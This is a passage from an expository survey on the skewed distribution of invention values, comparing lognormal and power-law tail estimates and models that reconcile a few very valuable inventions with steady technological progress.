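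The average disruption score of papers can fall because researchers publish many more ordinary papers, even if great discoveries haven't become rarer. One study found that the share of papers with a positive disruption score fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020, while the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same.

Ashouri and colleagues propose a measure on which obscure patents are less likely to score highest. They rank each patent within its industry by citations, new combinations of keywords and the CD index, and scale each rank from 0 to 1. The patent's score is approximately the lowest of the three. They chose this rule because it best distinguished 105 patents by members of the US National Inventors Hall of Fame from a random sample. About 0.2% of all patents score 0.9 or more, and those average 18 citations in five years.

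The rule can underrate important inventions. The patent on the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA that is fundamental to modern biotechnology, ranks very high on citations and disruption but lower on new keyword combinations, which limits its score. Ranks also omit the size of the gaps between patents, so the best patent in an industry scores close to 1 whether it is twice or a thousand times as important as the next.

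## Lognormal or power law: the shape of the upper tail

Fees, surveys, licence income and citations all show that a few inventions are much more valuable than the rest, but not how much more valuable the very best can be. That depends on the shape of the distribution's upper tail. Economists have been testing since the 1990s whether the tail is lognormal or follows a power law. They still disagree, mainly because the two curves are almost identical where most of the data lie.

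### Why the curves look alike

The logarithm of the lognormal density is

ln p(x) = constant − ln x − (ln x − μ)² / (2σ²).

On a plot of log density against ln x, a lognormal distribution is a parabola and a Pareto distribution is a straight line. The parabola is flatter when σ, the standard deviation of ln x, is larger, and a short piece of a flat parabola looks straight. In the inventor surveys σ is between 2.0 and 2.4, which is large enough that the upper tail of invention values looks nearly straight even if the values are lognormal.

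The table compares a lognormal with σ = 2 to a Pareto tail that starts at the lognormal's 90th percentile. The Pareto tail has α = 1.06, the estimate a researcher would get from the values above that point in a very large lognormal sample. Values in the table are multiples of the median.

| Share of inventions worth more | Lognormal, σ = 2 | Pareto tail, α = 1.06 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 13 | 13 |
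| 1 in 20 | 27 | 25 |
| 1 in 100 | 105 | 115 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 480 | 1,020 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,700 | 9,000 |
| 1 in a million | 13,500 | 700,000 |

The lognormal and power-law curves stay within about 10% of each other up to the most valuable 1% of inventions. A sample of 1,000 inventions contains only about ten beyond that point, so the choice between the curves depends on those ten. *Probability and expected frequency of breakthroughs* (2018) shows the same pattern in citations to scientific papers. A power law fitted to the tail of a lognormal distribution matched it over a long stretch and clearly differed only at the last few points.

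### Straight lines on a log-log plot

The oldest test dates from Vilfredo Pareto's work on wealth in the late 19th century. The researcher plots the share of values above x against x, both on logarithmic scales. A power law gives a straight line with slope −α.

In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) drew 100 values each from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential distribution, all above the same minimum. All three samples looked roughly straight on this plot, so the straight line that a power law must produce is not enough to identify one.

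Ordinary regression can also give the wrong slope. Clauset and colleagues generated 10,000 values from a power law with a tail index of 1.5 and fitted lines to histograms of them. The estimates were 0.39 with bars of equal width and 0.19 with bars that widened as values rose. The standard errors were only 0.05 and 0.02, so they did not reveal how far off the estimates were. Regressions on the cumulative plot were much more accurate, with estimates of 1.48 and 1.49.

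### The Hill estimator and its cut-off

Maximum likelihood avoids the plot. It finds the α that makes the observed values most probable, given that they follow a power law above x_min. If k values exceed x_min, the answer is

α̂ = k / Σ ln(x_i / x_min),

which statisticians call the Hill estimator. Its standard error is about α̂/√k.

Suppose five patents exceed a cut-off of $1 million and are worth $1.2 million, $1.5 million, $2.5 million, $5 million and $30 million. The logarithms of their ratios to the cut-off add up to 6.5, so α̂ is 5/6.5, or 0.77, with a standard error of 0.34. With 50 patents and the same estimate, the standard error would be 0.11. Clauset and colleagues suggest a rough minimum of 50 observations.

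The estimate depends heavily on the cut-off. A cut-off that is too low includes values that don't follow the power law, and one that is too high leaves so few values that the estimate becomes erratic. Some researchers take the top 10% of values, or plot α̂ against the cut-off and look for a level stretch. Clauset and colleagues instead fit a power law above each possible cut-off, measure the largest gap between the fitted and observed cumulative distributions, and choose the cut-off with the smallest gap. In their simulations this worked well with about 1,000 or more values in the tail, far more than most studies of invention values have.

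The Hill estimator produces an estimate of the tail exponent even when the data don't follow a power law. The next table shows the estimates it would produce for very large lognormal samples.

| Values used | σ = 2 | σ = 2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top 25% | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Top 10% | 1.06 | 0.84 |
| Top 1% | 1.48 | 1.18 |
| Top 0.1% | 1.81 | 1.44 |

A power law with an α of 0.67 would have an infinite mean, but the lognormal that produces this estimate has a finite mean, about 23 times its median. A lognormal can be distinguished from a power law because the estimate of α keeps rising as the cut-off rises, but with only a few dozen values in the tail, sampling error easily hides the rise.

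### Comparing likelihoods

To choose between the two shapes, Clauset and colleagues fit both to the values above the cut-off and calculate

R = Σ [ln p_P(x_i) − ln p_L(x_i)],

where p_P and p_L are the fitted Pareto and lognormal densities. A positive R favours the Pareto and a negative R the lognormal. Because chance alone can push R away from zero, they compare it with the size of its expected fluctuations, and treat the result as undecided if R is too small. In simulations, allowing for undecided cases reduced wrong classifications to a few per thousand.

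They also test whether a power law is plausible at all. The test generates many artificial samples from the fitted power law and counts how many fit a power law worse than the real data do. If 10% or fewer fit worse, they rule the power law out. With 100 values or fewer, the test typically could not rule out a power law even when the data came from a lognormal or exponential distribution.

Above any cut-off, a lognormal with a very low μ and a very large σ is almost the same curve as a Pareto. Unless researchers exclude such extreme parameter values, the lognormal can fit the tail at least about as well as the Pareto, so a likelihood comparison can give strong evidence against a power law but hardly ever strong evidence for one.

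### The case for the lognormal

Scherer (1996), in *The Size Distribution of Profits from Innovation*, examined university royalties, drug profits and returns on start-ups, and found them closer to a lognormal than to a Pareto. Harhoff and colleagues then compared three curves on the surveyed values of full-term German patents, using plots and maximum likelihood. Besides the lognormal and a one-parameter Pareto, they tried the three-parameter Singh-Maddala distribution,

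P(X > x) = [1 + (x/b)^a]^(−q).

This curve bends at lower values and becomes a power law with tail index aq at higher values. The lognormal still appeared to fit best.

Scherer and colleagues later measured slopes on log-log plots, first for all the observations in each data set and then for the most valuable ones, usually about a quarter of the sample or somewhat more.

| Data set | Slope, all values | Slope, upper tail | Values in the tail |
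| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German patents, German owners | 0.42 | 0.87 | 81 |
| German patents, American owners | 0.32 | 0.43 | 63 |
| Harvard licences | 0.41 | 0.71 | 30 |
| Licences of six US universities | 0.50–0.52 | 0.61–0.65 | 153–233 |
| Start-ups, Venture Economics | 0.60 | 0.97 | 136 |
| Start-ups, Horsley Keogh | 0.77 | 0.90 | 285 |
| New drugs, 1970s | 0.43 | 1.22 | 23 |
| New drugs, 1980–84 | 0.41 | 1.36 | 17 |

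In every row the slope is steeper in the tail, as it would be under a lognormal. If a single power law covered the whole range, the two slopes would be equal. But this curvature isn't conclusive evidence against a power law. Scherer and colleagues took 200 artificial values from a Pareto distribution, which is a power law, and let each one raise or lower its neighbours' values, as related patents might. The plot became curved.

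### The case for a power law tail

Silverberg and Verspagen (2007), in *The size distribution of innovations revisited*, agree that the whole distribution resembles a lognormal, but argue that its upper tail is heavier. They used citations to European and US patents, Trajtenberg's CT scanner patents, Harvard's licence income, and patent valuations from the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. For citations and licence income, they applied the Hill estimator with cut-offs chosen by a statistical procedure. For the Dutch and British answers, which came in ranges of value, they used a version of maximum likelihood for grouped data.

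The tail index was between about 0.6 and 1 for money returns and between 3 and 5 for citations. In an earlier version of the study, Silverberg and Verspagen (2004), the index for returns was around 0.7. With an index this low, money returns have infinite variance and probably an infinite mean. The citation indices were roughly constant over time, and lower for US patents than for European ones.

The tail indices of returns and citations differ too much for a citation count to be a simple stand-in for value. If value rises with citations to the power b, the tail index of value is the citation index divided by b. Trajtenberg's b of 1.3 would turn a citation index of 3 into a value index of 2.3. Getting down to the 0.7 for returns would require a b above 4. Trajtenberg measured social value, whereas the returns are private, and differences in market size probably make profits more unequal in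 a way that citations don't capture.

### How the same kind of data gives two answers

Much of the disagreement comes from where each study starts the tail. Sanditov reports that Harhoff and colleagues included every German patent worth more than 23,000 marks. That cut-off is not far above the fees each owner had paid, so it probably kept most of the sample, including the curved lower part, which a simple Pareto was bound to fit badly. Silverberg and Verspagen set a higher cut-off and found that a Pareto fits the tail better than a lognormal. However, any smooth curve looks straighter over a shorter range, and a higher cut-off leaves fewer values for detecting a bend.

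Small samples add to the uncertainty. With only 30 Harvard licences in the tail, the Hill estimate of α is 0.71 with a standard error of about 0.13, so a true value just below 1 is plausible. That standard error reflects only chance variation and assumes the tail is a power law.

A simulation by Scherer and colleagues shows how easily a lognormal can be mistaken for a power law at this scale. They followed 100 imaginary companies, each starting at $1,000, whose values grew by an average of 1.03% a month with a standard deviation of 18.6%, the volatility of real start-up shares. Repeated random multiplication leads to a lognormal distribution, here with a σ of about 2.

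| Months elapsed | Top 10 companies hold | Slope, 25 leading companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 24 | 31% | 2.29 |
| 48 | 49% | 1.23 |
| 72 | 58% | 1.07 |
| 96 | 62% | 1.09 |
| 120 | 67% | 1.00 |

After ten years, the leading simulated companies had a slope of 1.00, on the border of an infinite mean, even though the process that generated them has a finite mean. The real companies had a slope of 0.7 to 0.8, so their tail may have been somewhat heavier than the simulated one, but that figure comes from only 13 companies.

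### What value classes can hide

Survey answers in classes need their own version of these methods. *Power-law distributions in binned empirical data* (2012) adapts the approach of Clauset and colleagues to such data. If n_j answers fall between the class limits b_j and b_(j+1), the likelihood uses only the probability of landing in each class:

ln L = Σ n_j ln[P(X > b_j) − P(X > b_(j+1))].

Everything above the last limit counts as one class, so the most valuable patents influence the estimate only through their number.

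The published PatVal shares allow a simple check of the tail's shape. The slope between any two class limits is the fall in the log of the share of answers above the limit, divided by the rise in the log of the limit.

| Range of values | Slope in the answers | Slope under the fitted lognormal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| €1–3 million | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| €3–10 million | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| €10–30 million | 0.66 | 1.11 |
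| €30–100 million | 0.70 | 1.35 |
| €100–300 million | 0.57 | 1.61 |

The slope in the answers hardly changes over a 300-fold range of values. At first sight, this is good evidence for a power law with a tail index close to Silverberg and Verspagen's 0.7, and it comes from thousands of answers instead of a few dozen.

But a small proportion of bad answers could produce the same pattern. Suppose 94% of the inventors' answers followed the fitted lognormal and the other 6% were picked at random from the ten classes. Then 7.7% of the answers would be above €10 million, 3.4% above €30 million, 1.5% above €100 million and 0.7% above €300 million. The actual shares were 7.2%, 3.5%, 1.5% and 0.8%. An error rate of 6% is plausible, since French inventors and managers gave answers at least three classes apart for about one patent in ten. The survey therefore can't distinguish a power law from a lognormal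 with some careless answers. A larger survey of the same kind wouldn't help, but accounting records for the patents in the top classes would.

### Later tests

Later studies have used better methods, but mostly on quantities other than the value of an invention. O'Neale and Hendy (2012), in *Power Law Distributions of Patents as Indicators of Innovation*, applied the methods of Clauset and colleagues to the number of European patent applications each applicant had filed, in 22 countries. The tail index ranged from 0.66 in Japan to 1.37 in Poland. A power law was plausible everywhere except Austria, Switzerland, Israel and Japan. They didn't report a comparison with a lognormal, which might fit as well or better. Whichever fits better, this is a distribution of patent counts, so a company with 10,000 minor patents ranks high in it even if none of its inventions is highly valuable.

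Studies of citations disagree about the shape of the tail. Valverde and colleagues found that the number of US patents with k citations is proportional to (k + k₀)^(−γ), which becomes a power law only at high counts. For scientific papers, *Probability and expected frequency of breakthroughs* concludes that a lognormal describes the whole distribution, including the most cited 1%. Both results provide little evidence about financial returns, because the tail indices for citations and returns are so far apart.

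### Processes that lead to each shape

A lognormal distribution arises when many independent factors multiply. If an invention's value is V₀ε₁ε₂…ε_T, its logarithm is a sum of many random terms, and such sums tend towards a normal distribution. Economists call this a Gibrat process. It is a natural description of an invention whose success depends on such factors as technical quality, timing, the skill of the sales force and the reactions of competitors.

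A small change to the process gives a power law. Suppose an invention's value grows at a steady rate g until something better replaces it, which happens with a constant chance δ a year. The chance of lasting beyond t years is exp(−δt), and by then the value has multiplied by exp(gt). Eliminating t gives

P(X > x) = x^(−δ/g).

If an invention's value grows 30% a year and it has a 20% chance of being replaced each year, the tail index is 0.67. This process differs from the lognormal one in that some inventions grow in value for far longer than others.

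Feedback can also create a power law. O'Neale and Hendy simulated a process in which each new patent goes either to a new applicant or to an existing one, chosen with probability proportional to the number of patents it already holds. The resulting tail index is 1 + γ, where γ is the number of applicants per patent. Sanditov's linear urn model works similarly, but its tail is exponential because its group of patents is fixed, and the power law requires newcomers to keep arriving. In *Modeling innovation by a kinetic description of the patent citation system*, Csárdi, Strandburg and colleagues estimated that this kind of feedback in US patent citations has strengthened since 1991. But linear feedback with newcomers can't explain the money returns, because 1 + γ is never below 1.

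Scherer and colleagues tried to simulate the skew of profits, and ordinary project risk alone produced far too little of it. They started with research on 16 companies in which the average project had a 57% chance of technical success, then a 65% chance of reaching the market, and then a 74% chance of earning an adequate return. When they varied these chances at random across 156 simulated firms with equal markets, the top 10% of firms earned only 24% of the profits.

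They then simulated races between companies to exploit a new market, with advantages for early entrants, price competition and eventual obsolescence. The results approached real data only when the markets were very unequal in size and larger markets did not attract more competitors. In the most skewed of the first 20 runs, the top 10% of winning firms took 54.5% of the profits, about the same share as the leading drugs of the 1970s. No run came close to the 80% to 90% that researchers find for patents.

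In these models, the same mechanisms can plausibly produce either a lognormal or a power-law tail, so a plausible explanation of how inventions gain value is weak evidence about which shape the tail has.

### When the largest value dominates

The dispute matters most to anyone who funds or owns many inventions. A larger portfolio has a more predictable average return if the mean value is finite, but not if the tail follows a power law with α below 1, because the largest single value then grows as fast as the total.

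The reason takes a few steps. Let n values follow a Pareto distribution with x_min = 1, and call the largest M. The other values then follow the same distribution cut off at M, and for large n their expected sum is about nαM^(1 − α)/(1 − α). Dividing by M gives nM^(−α) × α/(1 − α). In large samples nM^(−α) has an average of 1, so the other values together come to α/(1 − α) times the largest on average. Adding the largest itself gives

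average of (total / largest) = 1/(1 − α).

The average ratio of a portfolio's total value to its largest single value does not depend on the number of inventions. At α = 0.7 the ratio averages 3.3, whether the portfolio holds a thousand inventions or a million. It averages 2.5 at α = 0.6 and 10 at α = 0.9. Doubling the number of inventions at α = 0.7 multiplies the typical total by 2.7, because the most valuable invention in the larger portfolio is usually worth much more.

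Under a lognormal with σ = 2, pooling inventions makes their total value more predictable, but only slowly. The total is typically about 12 times the largest single value for 1,000 inventions and about 470 times for a million. So a company with a thousand patents depends heavily on its best few under either distribution, but the total value of a whole country's inventions is much more predictable under the lognormal than under the power law.

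With either a lognormal or a Pareto distribution, an extraordinarily large total from a fixed number of inventions almost always comes from one extraordinarily large value, not from many moderately good ones. Maleki Almani gives this as the defining property of subexponential distributions, a class that includes both. A research programme with spectacular returns should therefore usually get them from a single project.

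### The size of markets as a limit

No invention can earn more than its customers can pay, so the mean value cannot really be infinite. If a power law with α = 0.7 held without limit, the largest of a million inventions worth more than €1 million each would typically be worth hundreds of trillions of euros, several times the world's yearly economic output. A million is not an absurd number of such inventions, given the millions of patents granted in the United States alone. At some point the tail must therefore fall faster than this power law.

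Any upper limit makes the mean finite, but the mean then depends on the limit. If inventions above €1 million follow a power law with α = 0.7 and none can exceed €10 billion, their average value is about €35 million. A limit of €100 billion raises the average to €71 million, and a limit of €1 trillion to €145 million. A modest sample would look much the same under all three limits.

Nobody knows the upper limit on an invention's value. Scherer and colleagues used value added minus payroll in 298 US manufacturing industries in 1987 as a proxy for the profits available to innovators. The largest industry had only about 12 times the average, and the top 10% had 45% of the total, with a slope of 1.41 in the upper quarter. Markets are very unequal in size, but less unequal than patents are in value. An invention confined to one existing industry would therefore soon reach its limit. But the most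 valuable inventions often serve several industries or create a new one, which makes past market sizes a poor guide to how much they can be worth.

The limit matters more for larger portfolios. At α = 0.7, a portfolio needs about 3,000 inventions worth more than €1 million before the largest would typically reach €100 billion. A smaller portfolio would rarely contain an invention near that limit, so its owner would depend on a single very valuable invention almost as much as if the mean were infinite.

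## How unequal inventions can add up to smooth progress

Although a few inventions hold most of the value, the costs of many products fall fairly steadily. Since T. P. Wright's 1936 study of aircraft production, researchers have often found that unit cost c and cumulative output y follow

c ∝ y^(−b).

In *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009) give a typical b of about 0.32, which means cost falls by about 20% each time cumulative output doubles. They plot such curves for coal plants, ethanol, photovoltaic cells and transistors. Some performance curves are much more erratic than others, so a good explanation has to allow for both smooth and erratic progress.

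Several mechanisms could reconcile smooth curves with unequal inventions. More than one may operate in the same technology, but each fails under different conditions.

### A valuable invention can be a small technical step

The evidence for extreme inequality concerns the monetary value of inventions, while performance curves track a technology's cost, speed or efficiency. An invention that cuts production costs by 1% in an industry with costs of $50 billion a year saves $500 million a year. One that halves costs in an industry with costs of $1 million a year saves $500,000 a year. The first invention is a thousand times as valuable, but it barely changes its industry's performance curve.

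Market power can widen the gap further. Kogan and colleagues point out that a patent on a minor scientific advance can earn large profits if it restricts competition very effectively.

Kortum (1994), in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, describes an economy in which the owner of the best version of a product competes with the owner of the second best. If the best version is y times as good, its owner can charge y times the cost of production, and yearly profit is

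profit = S(1 − 1/y),

where S is yearly sales. A 10% improvement earns its owner 9% of sales, a doubling earns 50%, and a hundredfold improvement earns 99%. Beyond the first 10%, even an enormous performance gain can therefore raise yearly profit only about elevenfold, whereas S can differ between markets by a factor of thousands. In this model, patents also become more valuable as the economy grows, although the typical improvement stays the same size.

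Market size probably can't explain all the inequality in value. Scherer and colleagues inferred from simulations that the profits available to innovators are themselves skewed, but markets seem to be less unequal than patents. Among 298 US manufacturing industries in 1987, the top 10% had 45% of all value added minus payroll, a rough proxy for those profits. That matches a lognormal distribution with a σ of about 1.16, compared with about 2.03 for PatVal patents. If market size varies independently of the other influences on value, the ratio of the squared σs gives its share of the variance in the logarithm of value, which is about a third. That share rises to about two thirds if half the variation in the inventors' answers is error.

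This explanation would fail if performance gains turned out to be as unequal as profits. CT scanners give some reason to think they could be, because Trajtenberg found that innovations from two years brought buyers 79% of a decade's gains. Those gains all came in one market, so differences between markets can't explain their concentration.

### Gains that multiply have logarithms that add

If n successive inventions improve a technology's performance by factors G₁ to Gₙ, the total improvement is the product of these factors, and its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. Taking logarithms shrinks large factors much more than small ones, so very unequal factors can have fairly similar logarithms.

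Suppose the gain factor has a Pareto distribution that starts at 1, the value for no improvement:

P(G > g) = g^(−α) for g ≥ 1.

Let L = ln G. Since L exceeds l exactly when G exceeds e^l,

P(L > l) = e^(−αl).

This is an exponential distribution, with a mean and a standard deviation of 1/α. In a year with n independent steps, the total logarithmic gain has a mean of n/α and a variance of n/α², so its standard deviation is √n/α. Dividing this by the mean gives

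relative variation = 1/√n.

The tail index cancels out, so it does not affect the relative variation. With 100 steps a year, yearly progress on a logarithmic scale varies by about 10% of its mean, and with 25 steps it varies by 20%. If the number of steps also follows a Poisson distribution with mean n, the relative variation is √(2/n), or about 14% when the mean is 100.

The result holds even when α is below 1 and the average gain factor is infinite, because the average logarithm is still finite. But a technology with a low α and many steps a year would improve implausibly fast. With α = 0.7, the index that Silverberg and Verspagen estimated for money returns, the average logarithm is 1.43, so a typical step multiplies performance by about 4.2. A technology that improves by 10% a year would average one such step every 15 years, and its performance curve would look like a staircase.

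α has to be about 1,050 for 100 steps a year to produce a 10% improvement. The average step then improves performance by 0.1%, and the largest of the 100 contributes only about 5% of the year's progress on average. A Pareto distribution with an index this high is still heavy-tailed by definition, but it has little in common with the distribution of patent values. Multiplication therefore explains smooth progress only when steps are small and frequent.

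Real cost data fit a multiplicative pattern, though not a perfectly regular one. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) model the costs of 53 technologies as a correlated geometric random walk with drift. In this model, the logarithm of cost falls by a fixed amount each year on average, but random shocks push it above or below that trend.

Some of the apparent smoothness also comes from how researchers plot the data. On a logarithmic chart that covers a thousandfold improvement, a sudden gain of 20% takes up less than 3% of the height.

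### When the logarithms are unequal too

The 10% figure for 100 steps depends on the logarithms having an exponential distribution. If the logarithms themselves are very unequal, progress varies much more. The table gives the standard deviation of a year's logarithmic progress as a percentage of its mean.

| Distribution of a step's logarithmic gain | 100 steps a year | 10,000 steps a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
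| Exponential | 10% | 1% |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 13% | 1.3% |
| Lognormal, σ = 2 | 73% | 7% |
| Lognormal, σ = 3 | 900% | 90% |
| Pareto, α = 1.2 | No finite value | No finite value |

If the logarithms had a tail index below 1, adding more steps would not make progress any smoother, because the largest step would dominate the sum however many there were.

The steps must also be independent. If the logarithmic gains of any two steps in the same year have a correlation of 0.1, the relative variation with 100 exponential steps rises from 10% to 33%. Adding more steps cannot bring it below 32%, the square root of the correlation. A new material or a better scientific theory could cause such a correlation by making many improvements possible at once.

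A single step that contributed a large share of a technology's logarithmic progress would be evidence against this explanation. To find out whether such steps occur, researchers have to trace measured progress to its sources, which they have done for only some technologies.

### Repeated search for a better design

The multiplication argument takes the size and number of steps as given. Search models derive them from trial and error.

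Muth (1986), in *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function*, explains falling costs by random search. A manufacturer tries one production method after another and switches only when a new one is cheaper. If the cost of each new method is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the expected lowest cost after t attempts is

c(t) = 1/(1 + t).

McNerney and colleagues explain the result intuitively. When the current cost is c, the chance that a new method is cheaper is also c, and a cheaper method halves the cost on average. Each success therefore brings the same percentage gain on average, but successes become rarer as the cost falls. More generally, if the chance of finding a cost below c is proportional to c^γ, then for large t

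c(t) ∝ t^(−1/γ).

A higher γ means that low costs are harder to find. This is the same kind of curve that Wright's successors found in real industries, except that it uses attempts in place of cumulative output.

The individual improvements behind this smooth average are extremely unequal. A successful new method is equally likely to cost anything between 0 and the old method's cost, c, so the chance that it improves on the old one by more than a factor g is 1/g. Improvement factors therefore follow a Pareto distribution with α = 1, which has an infinite mean. For other values of γ, α equals γ.

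Successes are also rare. The chance that the latest of t attempts is the best so far is 1/t, so t attempts produce about ln t + 0.58 successes on average. The first thousand attempts produce about 7.5, and the next thousand produce 0.7. A single search therefore lowers cost in occasional steps, consistent with the irregular improvements that Muth also set out to explain. The cost of a whole product falls more smoothly because it is the sum of many components' costs, each lowered by a separate search. With γ = 1 and n independent components that cost about the same, total cost varies by roughly 1/√n around its trend, or 10% for 100 components.

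### Designs with interacting parts

Components are seldom independent, since a lighter aircraft engine may need a different mounting and a different wing. McNerney and colleagues allow for this by giving each component a list of the components it affects, including itself. An attempt at improvement has four steps:

1. Pick a component at random.
2. Find the d components on its list.
3. Draw a new cost for each of them at random.
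4. Keep the new costs only if their sum is lower than before.

With more components on the list, more of the new costs have to be low at the same time. When every component costs a tenth of its initial maximum, and γ = 1, an attempt succeeds 10% of the time if d = 1 but only about 0.1% of the time if d = 4. In the long run, cost falls as

c(t) ∝ t^(−1/(γd*)),

where d* is the "design complexity". If every component affects the same number of components, d* is simply d. A γd* of 3 gives the typical fall of about 20% for each doubling.

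A component can improve through an attempt on any component that affects it. When the lists differ in length, the shortest of those components' lists determines how fast it improves in the long run. The component whose shortest list is longest improves most slowly, and d* is the length of that list. Such components are the design's bottlenecks because they eventually make up most of the cost.

Progress is smoother when a design has several bottlenecks than when it has one. McNerney and colleagues simulated three seven-component designs 50,000 times each. In one design, four components were equally slow to improve, and costs fell steadily because their random improvements averaged out. In another, a single component was much slower to improve than the rest. It came to dominate the total cost, which then stayed flat for long stretches, with occasional large drops. A design with two dominant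 components was in between.

This model can explain why some performance curves are steady and others erratic, and researchers can test it using the design charts that engineers already draw up. Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, ran the first empirical test of the predicted link between interactions and the speed of improvement, and concluded that interactions slow improvement. A technology with one dominant bottleneck but a steady curve would count against the model's separate prediction about smoothness.

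McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that real engineers don't search at random and often change how the parts of a design interact. Cunningham's draft essay on innovation, *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, distinguishes "random" landscapes, where testing one design reveals nothing about another, from "regular" ones, which have an underlying structure. Newtonian mechanics, for example, lets engineers predict the stability of any bridge. In a regular landscape, one discovery could lead to many improvements in quick succession, making progress less smooth than random search implies.

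### The best of a growing number of draws

Random search for better designs slows down over time, but productivity in the United States has grown at a fairly steady percentage rate. *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) reports that patenting and productivity growth stayed roughly constant over four decades while research employment rose sixfold. In Kortum's model, researchers have to try more and more ideas to find an improvement, because each new idea must beat all the earlier ones.

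Charles Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, gives a general rule for how the best draw improves. Let Z be the best of K independent draws, and let F̄(Z) be the chance that the next draw beats it. As K grows, K × F̄(Z) settles into an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, whatever continuous distribution the draws come from. So, apart from random variation,

F̄(Z) ≈ 1/K.

For a Pareto distribution, F̄(Z) is Z^(−α), so Z grows as K^(1/α). If the number of draws grows at a yearly rate g, then

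growth of the best draw = g/α.

Kortum's central result is that the expected percentage improvement stays the same, however good the current technology is, only under a Pareto distribution. A constant flow of successful ideas can then produce constant percentage growth. Other distributions require different numbers of draws, as the table shows (constants omitted).

| Distribution of draws | Best of K draws grows as | Draws so far must grow |
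| --- | --- | --- |
| Pareto | K^(1/α) | Exponentially |
| Lognormal | exp(√(ln K)) | As exp(t²), where t is time |
| Exponential | ln K | As 2^N, with N growing exponentially |
| Normal | √(ln K) | As 2^N, with N growing exponentially |
| Logarithm is Pareto with α = 1 | exp(K) | By a constant number each year |

In the last row, a constant research effort is enough for exponential growth, but the random shocks to growth are so large that they have no finite mean. Charles Jones also notes that this case implies much more inequality in firm size than economists observe, which is some indirect evidence against very heavy-tailed logarithms.

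Growth in Kortum's model is smooth because the economy has infinitely many products, so the randomness averages out completely. Any one product still improves in discrete steps. If cumulative research grows by 4% a year, each product gets a patentable improvement once every 25 years on average. With 10,000 products, there would be about 400 improvements a year, and yearly growth would vary by about 7% of its mean. The model can therefore explain steady growth in a whole economy better than it can explain a smooth curve for a single technology.

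Kortum reports that estimates of 1/α from productivity data are generally below 0.1, which implies an α above 10. With such values, industrial research accounts for only 10% to 20% of observed productivity growth in his model.

### Thin tails and combinations of ideas

Charles Jones proposes that new ideas are combinations of existing ones, like recipes made from ingredients. If a recipe can include or leave out each of N ingredients, there are 2^N possible recipes. When N grows exponentially, the value of the best recipe can grow at a constant percentage rate, even if recipes' values are drawn from a distribution without a heavy tail.

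The number of draws must grow that fast because good draws from thin-tailed distributions quickly become rare. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on models of innovation, illustrates this with a standard normal distribution. If current productivity is 0, half of new combinations are better. At a productivity of 1, about one in six are better, and at 5, fewer than one in three million are.

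In this model, progress should become smoother over time as ingredients accumulate. Suppose draws are exponential and productivity grows by 3% a year. With 100 ingredients, a typical new best recipe improves on the last by 1.4%, and about two improvements arrive each year. With 1,000 ingredients, the typical improvement is 0.14%, and about 21 arrive each year. The relative variation in annual growth is √(2/n), where n is the average number of improvements a year, so it falls from almost 100% to about 31%.

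Patent counts can help to compare the two models, because Kortum's requires a constant flow of successful ideas and the combinatorial one requires a growing flow. The United States granted about 40,000 patents to domestic inventors in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, which fits Kortum's model, but 186,000 in 2019. Legal changes may have contributed to the later rise, so Charles Jones also looked at 129 technology classes between 1950 and 1990, before most of those changes took effect, and found that patenting fell in only eight. The number of breakthrough patents, identified from their texts, rose about fourfold between 1900 and 1980. Jones concludes that the evidence favours many small ideas over a constant number of large ones, but admits that none of these measures is very good.

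Nobody can test all 2^N recipes, since 266 ingredients already give about as many combinations as there are atoms in the observable universe. Charles Jones replies to this objection that people can reject most bad combinations without effort, much as a chess grandmaster ignores most legal moves. If every combination took real resources to test, testing could not keep up with the number of combinations, and growth would slow.

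### Bottlenecks, complements and slow adoption

A huge advance in one component may improve the whole product only slightly. If a component accounts for 10% of a product's cost, making it ten times cheaper cuts the total by 9%, which improves performance by a factor of 1.10. Making it free would raise that factor only to 1.11. The same tenfold advance in a component that accounts for 90% of the cost makes the product 5.3 times cheaper. Bottlenecks therefore smooth progress as long as no single component dominates. McNerney and colleagues found the same condition for steady curves.

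Bottlenecks also limit how much one advance can speed up research. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models research as a set of tasks that all contribute to progress:

rate of progress ∝ [∫ r(j)^θ dj]^(1/θ), with θ < 0.

Here r(j) is the output of task j, and a more negative θ means that weak results on one task hold back the rest more. Machines, from microscopes to AI, do some tasks best, and people do the others best. A 1% increase in the machines' productivity speeds up progress by 1% times the machines' share of research spending. Suppose machines handle half the tasks at the same cost as people and then become infinitely productive at them. By Jones's formula, the same budget would bring progress four times as fast if θ is −1, and only twice as fast if the tasks can't substitute for each other at all.

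Some inventions reach their full value only after others have been made. Desk lamps and car headlights could come only after the light bulb, and each needed further inventions of its own. According to Charles Jones, the most advanced machines for printing computer chips combine inputs from 5,000 suppliers. He also cites research finding that more than 80% of all technologies ever developed still appear in new patents. An important invention can therefore make many small contributions to progress over decades.

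Slow adoption also smooths averages. If a new machine is twice as efficient as its predecessor, and an industry replaces a tenth of its machines each year, the average efficiency of the machines in use rises by 10% in the first year and by about 5% in the tenth, even though the invention was a single jump. When great inventions arrive at irregular intervals, their adoption periods can overlap and fill many of the gaps between them.

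This can smooth an economy's productivity or the average performance of equipment in use, but not the performance of the best machine on sale each year, which jumps as soon as a better machine appears. If that performance also rises smoothly, there must be another reason.

Lags of this kind are hard to confirm. Breakthrough patents rose roughly eightfold between 1980 and 2002, without a matching rise in economic growth. Charles Jones thinks long and variable lags must be part of the reason, along with measurement errors. But a lag of unknown length can reconcile almost any burst of invention with steady growth, so testing this explanation requires independent evidence of how fast each invention spread.

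### Waves in the value of patents

Growth in a whole economy is not perfectly smooth, and some of its swings seem to follow changes in the value of new inventions. Kogan and colleagues added up their share-price estimates for all patents granted in a year and divided by the size of the economy:

index = total value of the year's patents / total output.

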